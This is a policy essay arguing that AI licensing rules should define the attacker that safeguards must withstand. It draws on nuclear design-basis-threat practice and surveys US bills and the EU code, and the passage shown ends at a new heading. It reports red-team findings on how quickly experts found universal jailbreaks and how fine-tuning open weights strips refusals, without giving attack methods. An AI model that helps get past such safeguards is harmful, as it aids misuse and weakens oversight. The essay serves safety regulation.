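# Specifying the attacker that frontier AI safeguards must withstand before a model is licensed

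## What a reference adversary is and why a licence needs one

A reference adversary is the attacker a safeguard must withstand, described by stated limits on skill, resources and access. The idea comes from the protection of nuclear plants. It matters for artificial intelligence because current bills would require official approval to develop or release a powerful model, and a regulator may grant that approval on the ground that the model's safeguards prevent misuse. That claim is neither true nor false until the regulator names the attacker, because a safeguard that stops a novice with a free afternoon may fail against a team of experts with six months.

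The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes attacks on two unnamed models released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a way to make the model answer requests about biological misuse. This took ten minutes for the first model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. The attacks then succeeded 98 and 89 per cent of the time, respectively. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. On that evidence, the second model's safeguards are adequate against an expert with an hour, but not against the same expert with a long working day.

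### The terms

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop misuse of a model. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (separate programs that watch a conversation for harmful content), and ban accounts. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts such measures into those that block harmful behaviour by the system, those that keep attackers from reaching the system, and those that keep the other two working over time. It leaves out protection against theft of the model. A licensing authority has reason to include it, since a thief who runs a private copy is not affected by account bans.

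A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* works across a class of harmful requests. A *red team* looks for jailbreaks on behalf of the model's owner or a regulator. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

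A model's *weights* are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model. One way to alter it is *fine-tuning*, which means training the finished model further. This can remove the model's refusals or add knowledge. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, so its developer cannot undo the release.

*Uplift* is how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, so it depends on who the attacker is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the critical threshold in biology as help that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skill attackers need. It adds that information alone may not get them past practical obstacles such as obtaining materials. A model can also extend what a trained specialist is able to do, which calls for different tests. A claim that a model gives "little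 uplift" can therefore easily be true of only one of these attackers. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, plans to separate the two effects in a working group on biological evaluations.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists its parts as objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The paper assumes that a system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, and names licensing among the decisions a safety case can inform. The *licensing finding* is the official determination, on evidence, that a model meets the legal condition for development or release. The reference adversary belongs to the scope of the safety case, as one of the conditions under which the argument holds, and the licensing finding is subject to the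 same condition.

### What a definition has to limit

An attacker definition can set limits on skill, subject knowledge, money, time, number of people, number of queries, access to the model and inside help. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a longer list for people who might attack a nuclear site. Its 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, includes funding, tools, practical skills, knowledge of the target, number of insiders, motive and intent.

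An attacker's skill at bypassing safeguards and knowledge of the subject need separate limits. For its cyber tests, the AI Security Institute grades difficulty by who could do the task: a technical non-expert, an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience, a practitioner with three to ten, or an expert with at least ten. That scale covers only one field. Someone good at jailbreaks may be unable to tell a sound laboratory protocol from a useless one, and a trained biologist may not know how to get past a classifier. The institute cautions that its success rates measure whether the model complied, not whether the answer was accurate or a novice could have used it.

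An attacker can trade money, time and people for one another. Ten people working for a week put in as many hours as one person working for ten weeks, and money can hire more people, so a limit on calendar time does little without a limit on team size. The *query budget* is the number of requests an attacker can send before the company stops them or they give up. It is a practical measure because the company can count requests on its own servers but can't count the hours an attacker spends thinking.

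Access probably changes the result more abruptly than any other limit on the attacker. The AI Security Institute reports that its experts needed about five hours to develop a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model hosted by its developer, and about twenty minutes for an open-weight one. Whoever holds the weights can switch off the monitoring and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer cannot fix a copy it does not host. Inside help matters for the same reason, because an employee who passes on the weights moves an outsider from the hardest kind of access to the easiest.

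A definition that fixes some of these quantities and leaves others open looks strict but sets no upper limit on the attacker's capability. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) concerns people who copy a model by training another one on its answers. It describes such an attacker by a query budget, a budget of distinct prompts and a type of access, and sets no limit on computing done on the attacker's own machines. That choice is reasonable there, since the provider governs only what passes through its own interface, but it would be a flaw in a licence. Suppose a rule requires safeguards to withstand an attacker who may send 1,000 queries through the public interface, and sets no other limit. That description fits both a hobbyist working over a weekend and a state laboratory with forty specialists and two years of preparation before the first query. The regulator would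 learn almost nothing about the laboratory from a red team that tested against the hobbyist, even though the rule covers both.

The opposite error is to assume the worst value on every scale at once. The IAEA instead advises that the attributes in a threat statement should form a combination that one adversary could credibly have. An attacker with unlimited money, an accomplice inside the company and a copy of the weights would defeat any present safeguard, so a licence that required resistance to such an attacker would amount to a ban.

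### Three uses of a definition

The most obvious use of a reference adversary is to set a test. The AI Security Institute wants companies that claim their safeguards prevent misuse to state which threat actors they considered and what assumptions they made, so that evaluators can look for relevant evidence. Without these details, results from different companies are hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, and sketches "safeguard levels" that evaluators would judge against different threat actors.

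Specifying the attacker also makes it easier to see when a test is weak. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. If a red team has only a week and a chat window and fails to break a model, it has tested the model only against an attacker with the same time and access. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind accept that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers. They propose to compensate by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. This is sensible, but nobody can judge how large those advantages should be without specifying how much effort the real attacker can make.

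A definition of the attacker can also divide responsibility between company and state. The IAEA tells governments to set a level of adversary capability above which the state, rather than the plant's operator, has the main duty to respond, though the operator may still have to assist. For AI, a company might be responsible for defending against criminals and small groups, and the government for defending against foreign intelligence services. This division works only if the state can act against the attackers assigned to it. The state can send soldiers to a nuclear plant, but if a foreign service quietly jailbreaks a hosted model, the state would first have to learn of the attack, probably from the company. Once a company has published the weights, neither can block an attacker's access to the model.

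To enforce a licence, a court or regulator must be able to tell a breach of duty from bad luck. If a statute required only that safeguards "prevent misuse", any successful jailbreak would prove a violation, and on the AI Security Institute's record, every system it had tested would have been in violation. If the statute required "reasonable" safeguards, the parties would argue after each incident over what was reasonable. If the licence instead specifies a bounded attacker, the court can decide as a question of fact whether the people who broke the model had more skill, time or access than the licence assumed. The answer may be hard to prove, but both sides know what they have to prove. A stated threat also helps the company. According to the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat*, it gives a consistent basis for requirements across facilities and keeps protection from being overdesigned.

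These uses favour attackers of different strengths. A tester wants an attacker somewhat stronger than the expected one, to leave a margin. A company that will be liable whenever an attacker within the specification succeeds wants a weaker one. The IAEA notes the same tension in nuclear security, where caution tends to raise the capabilities assumed in a threat statement and cost–benefit considerations may lower them. The strength chosen is partly a political decision, and a licensing finding should not present it as a measurement.

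### Why attackers do not fail like pumps

Much of safety engineering relies on counting failures. If a type of pump has failed to start once in a thousand attempts over many years, and nothing about the pump or its use has changed, then one in a thousand is a fair estimate for next year. If a second pump is added that fails independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million. Shah and colleagues think this kind of reasoning has a place in AI when a system causes harm by mistake, where standard practices such as testing can reduce the risk drastically. They treat misuse separately because the user is then an adversary.

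Suppose a safeguard fails on one harmful request in a thousand, measured on a large and varied set. An attacker who simply keeps trying, with each attempt independent of the last, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success within a thousand attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real attackers learn from each refusal and reuse what works, so the safeguard's failure rate against them soon gets closer to 100 per cent. They also tell other people what works. The ten-minute break that the AI Security Institute recorded was quick because somebody else had already found and published the weakness.

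Attackers also choose where to attack. For the same model, the institute's experts needed five hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological requests and ten minutes for requests of another kind. An average of the two times would describe neither case. Attackers who do not care which model they use can also choose the least protected one on the market, which no licence holder controls.

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) models an attacker who has their own aims and can observe the defender's controls before deciding how to attack. The defender is unsure of those aims, so they assign probabilities to them and simulate the attacker's choice many times. The resulting forecast is based on beliefs about what the attacker wants and can do, whereas an engineer's forecast is based on a record of failures. When a safeguard changes, the attacker's best choice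 can change too, so a record of attacks on the old safeguard may not predict attacks on the new one.

*Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) shows mathematically that, when there are many possible targets, a calculating attacker does more damage than random events, but money spent on defence also does more good. Random events mostly strike undefended places, whereas a calculating attacker goes for the most valuable targets, where the defender can also concentrate protection. This gives some support to companies that put their strongest safeguards on biological misuse, provided they have guessed correctly what attackers value.

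This difference limits how far licensing can reuse methods from older kinds of approval. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the annual chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. Engineers can use test data to help estimate this probability for a mechanical fault, but for misuse it depends on who tries, how hard they try and what methods they use. A reference adversary fixes those inputs so that the rest of the argument can proceed.

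### Whether a finding stays true

Suppose a regulator finds in January that a model withstands one expert working for five hours through the public interface. In March somebody publishes a new universal jailbreak that lets any expert get past the model's safeguards in ten minutes. The finding is now false, although neither the model nor the definition of the attacker has changed. The regulator could avoid this by limiting the attacker to methods known in January. The finding would then remain true, but it would not show whether the model withstands the attackers it faces in March.

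In 2024 the AI Security Institute listed newly discovered ways to circumvent safeguards among the outside developments that can change what a model will do after testing. It advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly, even those that were robust enough at release. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected capability gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for a fixed amount of extra training, after which the developer must write a new case. A similar allowance for better attacks would need a forecast of how fast attacks improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, AI may itself shift the balance between attackers and defenders, sometimes unpredictably.

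Defenders improve as well, and the step from ten minutes to seven hours took only six months. Whether a finding against a fixed attacker stays true therefore depends on whether the company can still repair its safeguards and whether those repairs keep up with published attacks. The company can usually make repairs if the model runs on its own servers. The safeguards on an open-weight model don't improve after release, while the attacker the regulator had in mind keeps getting stronger.

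## What licensing bills and codes say about the attacker

No federal law in the United States requires a licence to develop or release a powerful AI model. Lawmakers, researchers and one large AI company have proposed controls, but they disagree about whether the government should license the model, the company or the inspectors. The text of the FRONTIER Act, a leading House bill, sets no limits on the attacker's skill, money, time or access, and neither do the published accounts of rival proposals. Somebody would therefore have to choose the reference adversary after the law took effect, and each proposal would leave that choice to someone different.

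### Earlier proposals

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licensing. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, and watch for new information afterwards. Misuse is one of the paper's main reasons for regulating, but the paper does not specify how capable an attacker the safeguards must withstand.

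In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that proposed an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. Companies would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, but they could meet these conditions while testing only against weak attackers. In December 2024, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill specified the kinds of weapon but not the strength of the attacker, and it lapsed with that Congress.

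### Approval before release

The 2026 proposal closest to a model licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute other advanced models that meet certain technical requirements, and a separate approval to deploy them. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would set safety requirements and inspect models before release. The bill is still in committee.

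The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems able to plan and carry out actions that could destroy humanity or take control away from people. That danger doesn't depend on an outside attacker. But a much weaker model can help someone make a weapon, and the department would have to judge its safeguards before approving it. Tom's Guide doesn't mention an attacker to use in that judgment, so the department would presumably have to define one in its safety requirements. Some company decision-makers who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and whether an executive was reckless about weak safeguards may depend on which attackers the department had told companies to expect.

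Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the company as well. Her National AI Charter Act is modelled on the oversight of national banks. She released it as a framework on 1 October and has not introduced it as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Each charter would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, and would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities.

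Any evidence about safeguards that a company submitted with its charter application would be out of date long before reapproval ten years later, since the AI Security Institute's tests showed that safeguards can improve greatly within six months. The approval of individual systems would therefore matter more, as would the safety and compliance certifications that executives would sign every quarter under penalty of perjury. To sign honestly, executives would need to know which attackers those certifications covered.

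Government testers could use the isolated testing facilities to find out what a model will answer and how hard it is to jailbreak. But a copy running in isolation would probably lack the account bans and customer monitoring that protect the commercial service. Unless the authority also tested the live service, it would learn little about an attacker who needs thousands of attempts and might lose several accounts while making them.

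### A licence for the verifier

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license inspectors instead of models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and lists the Democrat Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A large developer would have to register before developing, deploying or operating such a model, but the only information it would have to give on the registration form is its identity, offices, owners and contacts.

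The bill would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess how developers manage catastrophic risk. Developers would have to hire one only if they have revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Before licensing a verifier, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also have to review the verifier's methods and find every part of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The verifier would report on the developer at least once every six months.

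Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things: given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; committed a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Only the weapons clause necessarily involves a person misusing the model, and it does not limit who that person can be.

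The weapons clause compares the model's help with public sources instead of with what a particular attacker already knows. The definition excludes information that anyone can find "in a substantially similar form" outside an AI model. Suppose a model turns facts from forty published papers into clear instructions for a beginner. A specialist who has read the papers gains little, while a novice may gain a lot. A verifier could argue that the exclusion applies because the facts were public, or that it doesn't because the instructions are new. If the clause named the attacker, the verifier would know whose gain to measure, though the meaning of "substantially similar" would still be unsettled.

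The standard for passing depends even more on the attacker. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $10 billion of benefits in a year and considers one kind of misuse that would cost $100 billion. If the verifier assumes that only novices will try it and puts their chance of success at 1 per cent, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the verifier instead assumes a well-funded team of specialists and puts the chance at 20 per cent, the expected loss is $20 billion and the same model, with the same safeguards, fails.

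At least two parties could supply the attacker definition that the FRONTIER Act lacks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for verifiers' assessments, and could include a reference adversary in either set. Each verifier would also describe its own benchmarks, metrics and methods in its licence application, and could define an attacker there. The Under Secretary's power to set minimum requirements for assessments seems wide enough to include a reference adversary, although the Office of Rep. Trahan calls the rulemaking power "narrow". The bill does not require the Under Secretary to include one.

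If the rules don't define the attacker, verifiers will probably choose different ones. A developer hires its own verifier, so it has a reason to prefer one that assumes a weak attacker. To counter this, the bill sets strict independence rules and requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier spotted the failure and recommended an adequate remedy. The threat of revocation should make verifiers more careful. But after a successful jailbreak, a verifier could argue that mitigation was acceptable against the attackers it considered, and the Under Secretary would have no defined attacker to cite in response.

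The bill also gives less attention to attack methods than to model development. A verifier's plan must explain how its methods will keep pace with technological and organisational changes in the development of frontier models, but the bill does not mention changes in how people attack them. Developers must report theft of model weights, loss of control and actual catastrophic harm as critical safety incidents. A universal jailbreak that has not yet caused such harm is not on that list, although it may be the best evidence that attackers have become stronger. If a verifier learned of such a jailbreak and decided that its earlier finding no longer held, it would have to report within seven days.

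### Powers to stop a model

A regulator can also let companies release models without approval but keep the power to intervene. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

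This reverses the usual burden of proof in licensing, where the applicant has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Here the government has to show that the danger is present or impending, and proof that a jailbreak exists might not be enough. The company could reply that nobody able to use the answers is trying to build a weapon. The Secretary would then need evidence about likely attackers, and some of that evidence would be secret.

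Before making a formal finding, the Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary had already published. Those methods could include a reference adversary, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, and a provisional order can go ahead without the assessment. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, so if an order were based on weak safeguards, the Secretary would have to decide how strong the repaired safeguards must be. The first official definition of an attacker might therefore appear in an emergency order written within days for a single company.

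Senate negotiators discussed a similar power. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a "duty of care" to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and a government power to block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Three days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand evidence that developers were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, writes that the negotiators had published no text by 14 September and were still arguing over who should run the tests.

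A duty of care could work without defining a fixed attacker, because courts are used to deciding what precautions were reasonable against foreseeable harm. The standard can also rise as attacks improve, without Congress amending the law. But a duty of care gives much less help to an official who has to decide before release, with no incident to examine and no earlier judgment about a comparable model. Government auditors would have to assume some level of attacker effort in their tests, and companies would soon treat that level as the real requirement.

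In October, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress on the government's power to halt AI models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to halt a model, and no other federal agency could independently stop one, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthropic has a clear interest in how such powers work because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

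Anthropic's draft bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act but lists fewer dangers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers and report any imminent risk of these kinds within 72 hours. The summary mentions no reference adversary. Evaluators would make the first assumptions about the attacker, and a judge would decide whether to accept them when the government asked for a halt.

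The Straits Times reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Judicial approval would protect a company against a hasty or political order. It would also require the government to persuade a judge, possibly within days, that an attacker it may never have identified is likely to succeed. If a definition of the attacker were agreed beforehand, the judge could at least compare the evidence with it.

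Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline he published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* says the outline calls for independent safety testing, with government authority to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further. A threshold for safeguards would have to specify how much effort they must withstand, but Common Dreams' summary gives no figure.

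Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes no attacker. The sponsors had not finished the bill's text and were still asking experts for comments, so they could easily add one.

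### An executive order and a European code

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims any licensing requirement but provides for classified benchmarks for AI models. A benchmark can contain an assumption about the attacker, for example in the help testers give the model or the number of attempts they allow. Outsiders cannot check that assumption if the benchmark is classified. A benchmark that measures only what a model can do also doesn't measure how much effort someone would need to get past the safeguards.

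The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring a named attacker, although it is not a licence. Providers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission does not approve models before release, but it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

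Under that chapter, a company must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors its security measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. A company that doesn't expect a foreign intelligence service to attack it could therefore leave such services out. The final text doesn't require any of the five levels of protection for model weights defined by RAND, a research organisation. It mentions RAND's report on those levels only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its own measures against.

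The Security Goal mainly concerns theft of the weights. For misuse through the ordinary interface, the chapter requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, but it does not quantify "sufficiently". Testers must try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities at least as skilfully as realistic misusers could. The company must also give its evaluators adequate time, staff and computing power, and tell the EU's AI Office what access and resources they had. An official could work out from this what kind of attacker the tests represented, but the code does not require the company to show that this attacker is as strong as the ones it expects.

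### Who should choose

Under the European code, companies largely choose the attacker, so they set the difficulty of the standard they have to meet. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen objected to this kind of arrangement in a letter to Senate leaders in September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition asked Congress to let the government rather than AI companies set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits mandatory. The letter doesn't discuss attackers, but its argument applies especially strongly to them, because a company could meet a standard that looked very strict just by assuming that nobody skilled would attack.

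Congress has good reason to keep detailed limits out of a statute. It is slow to amend its laws, and a limit of, say, 1,000 queries might be obsolete within a year. Officials can revise rules more often, and the FRONTIER Act would make the Under Secretary review the requirements for safety frameworks every year. But a law can still require officials to choose the numbers. A short clause requiring the regulator to define a reference adversary and explain the choice would fix most of the problem.

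Congress had passed none of these bills by December 2026, and those already introduced will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless it acts first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both houses, and that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors, but do not include a definition of the attacker. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, and Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. But sponsors will have to reintroduce bills that lapse, and can add the missing definition when they do.

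| Text | Official decision | Attacker named? | Who would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | Possible licence to develop or deploy | No | Standard-setters and the licensing body |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Licence for developers | No | Independent oversight body |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Review of frontier models | No; kinds of weapon only | Commerce Department office |
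| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Licence for verifiers; emergency orders | No | Under Secretary, verifiers, Secretary of Commerce |
| Senate draft (2026) | Power to block a release | None reported | Commerce Department and federal courts |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Authorisation to develop; approval to deploy | None reported | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Jayapal framework (2026) | Ten-year company charter; approval of high-risk systems | None reported | Charter authority and government testers |
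| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Court order halting a model | None reported | Registered evaluators, then a federal judge |
| SAFE AI Act outline (2026) | Emergency power to stop a model | None in the sponsors' announcement | Sponsors, while the text is unfinished |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | No licence; classified benchmarks | Not publicly | Officials who write the benchmarks |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No licence; Commission can restrict or recall a model | Partly: broad types, for security measures | The company, under AI Office supervision |

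## The design basis threat for nuclear plants

American nuclear regulation has defined an attacker, called the *design basis threat*, since 1979, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses commercial reactors. Plant operators use the description to plan their guard forces, barriers and training, and the commission uses it to judge those plans. Congress has not yet defined an attacker for AI.

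### The published attacker

Section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*, contains the current design basis threat. It covers theft of nuclear material and *radiological sabotage*, which means a deliberate act that could expose the public to radiation. Power reactors must guard only against sabotage. Their operators must prepare for an armed assault, an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack.

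| Attribute | What the rule publishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | One group, several groups or separate individuals, through one or more entry points | Number of attackers |
| Training | Military skills, willingness to kill or die, and enough knowledge to find the equipment that matters | Level of training |
| Inside help | Active, passive or both, from someone who knows the plant | Number of insiders |
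| Weapons | Hand-held automatic weapons, silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents | Exact types and amounts |
| Vehicles | Land and water vehicles, for transport or as bombs | Size of the bombs |
| Cyber attack | Only the words "a cyber attack" | Skill, time and access |

The rule gives least detail on cyber attacks, which resemble attacks on an AI model more closely than anything else on the list.

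The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withholds the number of attackers, the size of the bombs and the exact weapons for security reasons. It keeps the details in "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. According to the commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that produced most of the present text, these documents are guidance without legal force. The commission can therefore revise them whenever the threat changes, as long as the new details fit the wording of the rule.

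Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. Industry commenters wanted the rule to incorporate the documents, so that companies would have a say in later changes. The commission rejected both objections and argued that the public text gave people enough to comment on. The arrangement lets officials respond quickly, but someone who reads only the regulation can't tell whether a plant must defeat five people or fifty, and so can't check whether a successful attack went beyond what the licence assumed.

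The published wording of the draft rule was also ambiguous. It described attackers able to operate "as one or more teams", and commenters pointed out that an operator could read "or" as a choice and prepare for a single team. The final rule lists every formation and requires a defence against each. An AI rule that required safeguards to withstand "jailbreaks or fine-tuning" could likewise be read as requiring a defence against only one of them.

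### How the commission sets the threat

The commission's staff work with law enforcement and intelligence agencies to review the tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and ask the commissioners to consider any new ones that could seriously affect plants. They don't try to cover every conceivable attack, because someone can always imagine a worse one. To set the size of the attacking force after 2001, the commission analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the rare very large ones. It also looked at the few known attacks on protected sites and at terrorist training manuals.

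This evidence still left room for judgment. Critics of the 2007 rule wanted plants to defend against a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001. The commission replied that one government report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, though it acknowledged that the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The relevant group had 19 members or about five, depending on which description one adopts, and no statistical method can settle that choice.

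The commission then excludes any threat that it can't reasonably expect a private security force to defeat. Guards can't legally use the most powerful military weapons, so the commission leaves out attackers whom only such weapons could stop. The attacker it specifies may therefore be weaker than the strongest one intelligence agencies expect.

### The revisions after 2001 and the question of cost

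The commission issued new requirements by order on 29 April 2003, nineteen months after the September 11 attacks. Operators had to strengthen their guard forces, add patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the plant and screen staff more thoroughly. In 2005 Congress told the commission to revise the regulation itself and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, and threats from air and water. The new rule took effect on 18 April 2007, more than five years after the attacks.

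The 2007 rule added sabotage by several groups at once, bombs carried by boat, cyber attacks, and the possibility of more than one insider. It also added attackers' willingness to die, which the commission had assumed since its first design basis threats but had not put in the text.

Commenters suspected that a "reasonable" threat meant one that plant operators could afford to defend against. The commission agreed that the law forbids it to weigh economic factors when it decides how much protection is adequate, and denied having done so. It conceded that it might consider the relative costs of different methods in its guidance on how to comply. That concession applies only to the choice of defences, but the confidential guidance also covers the attacker's strength, so outsiders can't check that the commission kept costs out of that part.

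The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already examined the 2003 revision. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found that plants had made efforts to upgrade security but that the commission should improve its process for setting the threat. GAO recommended that the commissioners develop explicit criteria for approving changes. The commission also reorganised its work so that its threat analysts would give senior managers an initial assessment before taking any part in collecting the industry's views, which another branch would evaluate first.

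Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, saying that the GAO report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" on the commission. The remedies guard against the risk that analysts will lower their estimate of the threat after hearing what companies can afford, but they don't establish that cost did lower it. An AI regulator would face the same risk, probably to a greater degree, because AI companies hold most of the records of attempted misuse. It could use the same remedy by assessing the threat before asking companies what they can defend against.

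### What the operator has to show

Specifying the attacker leaves open how certain the defence must be. The current rules require a power reactor's security programme to provide "high assurance" that the plant's activities pose no unreasonable risk to public health and safety. In 2016 the commissioners decided that this meant the same as "reasonable assurance", the standard in reactor safety, and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. Neither phrase sets a probability of success. The operator must have a programme that can detect, assess, intercept and neutralise the attackers. The commission reviews the operator's security plan and inspects how the operator carries it out.

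It also stages mock attacks, known as *force-on-force* exercises. A team plays the attackers, within the limits of the design basis threat, and tries to reach targets inside the plant while the guards try to stop it. The team studies the plant's defences beforehand and can attack together or split up, whichever suits the site. The exercise therefore tests the guards against an opponent who looks for their weakest point, as a red team does with an AI model.

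The commission has run these exercises since 1991. After September 2001, it began holding them at each plant every three years instead of every eight. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to hand the exercises over to the operators. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the commission will stop leading them by 2028 and will then observe one exercise conducted by the operator. Jeremy Groom, a senior official at the commission, told Nuclear News that the commission would still choose the target. He said operators would make the exercises more realistic because they know their plants better.

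The commission will also stop labelling the results "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". Groom argued that the labels made both sides care more about winning than learning. He may be right about training, but a licensing authority also needs to know whether the guards stopped the attackers. Without the labels, it will have to work that out from a more detailed account of an exercise the operator helped plan.

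### Attackers above the line

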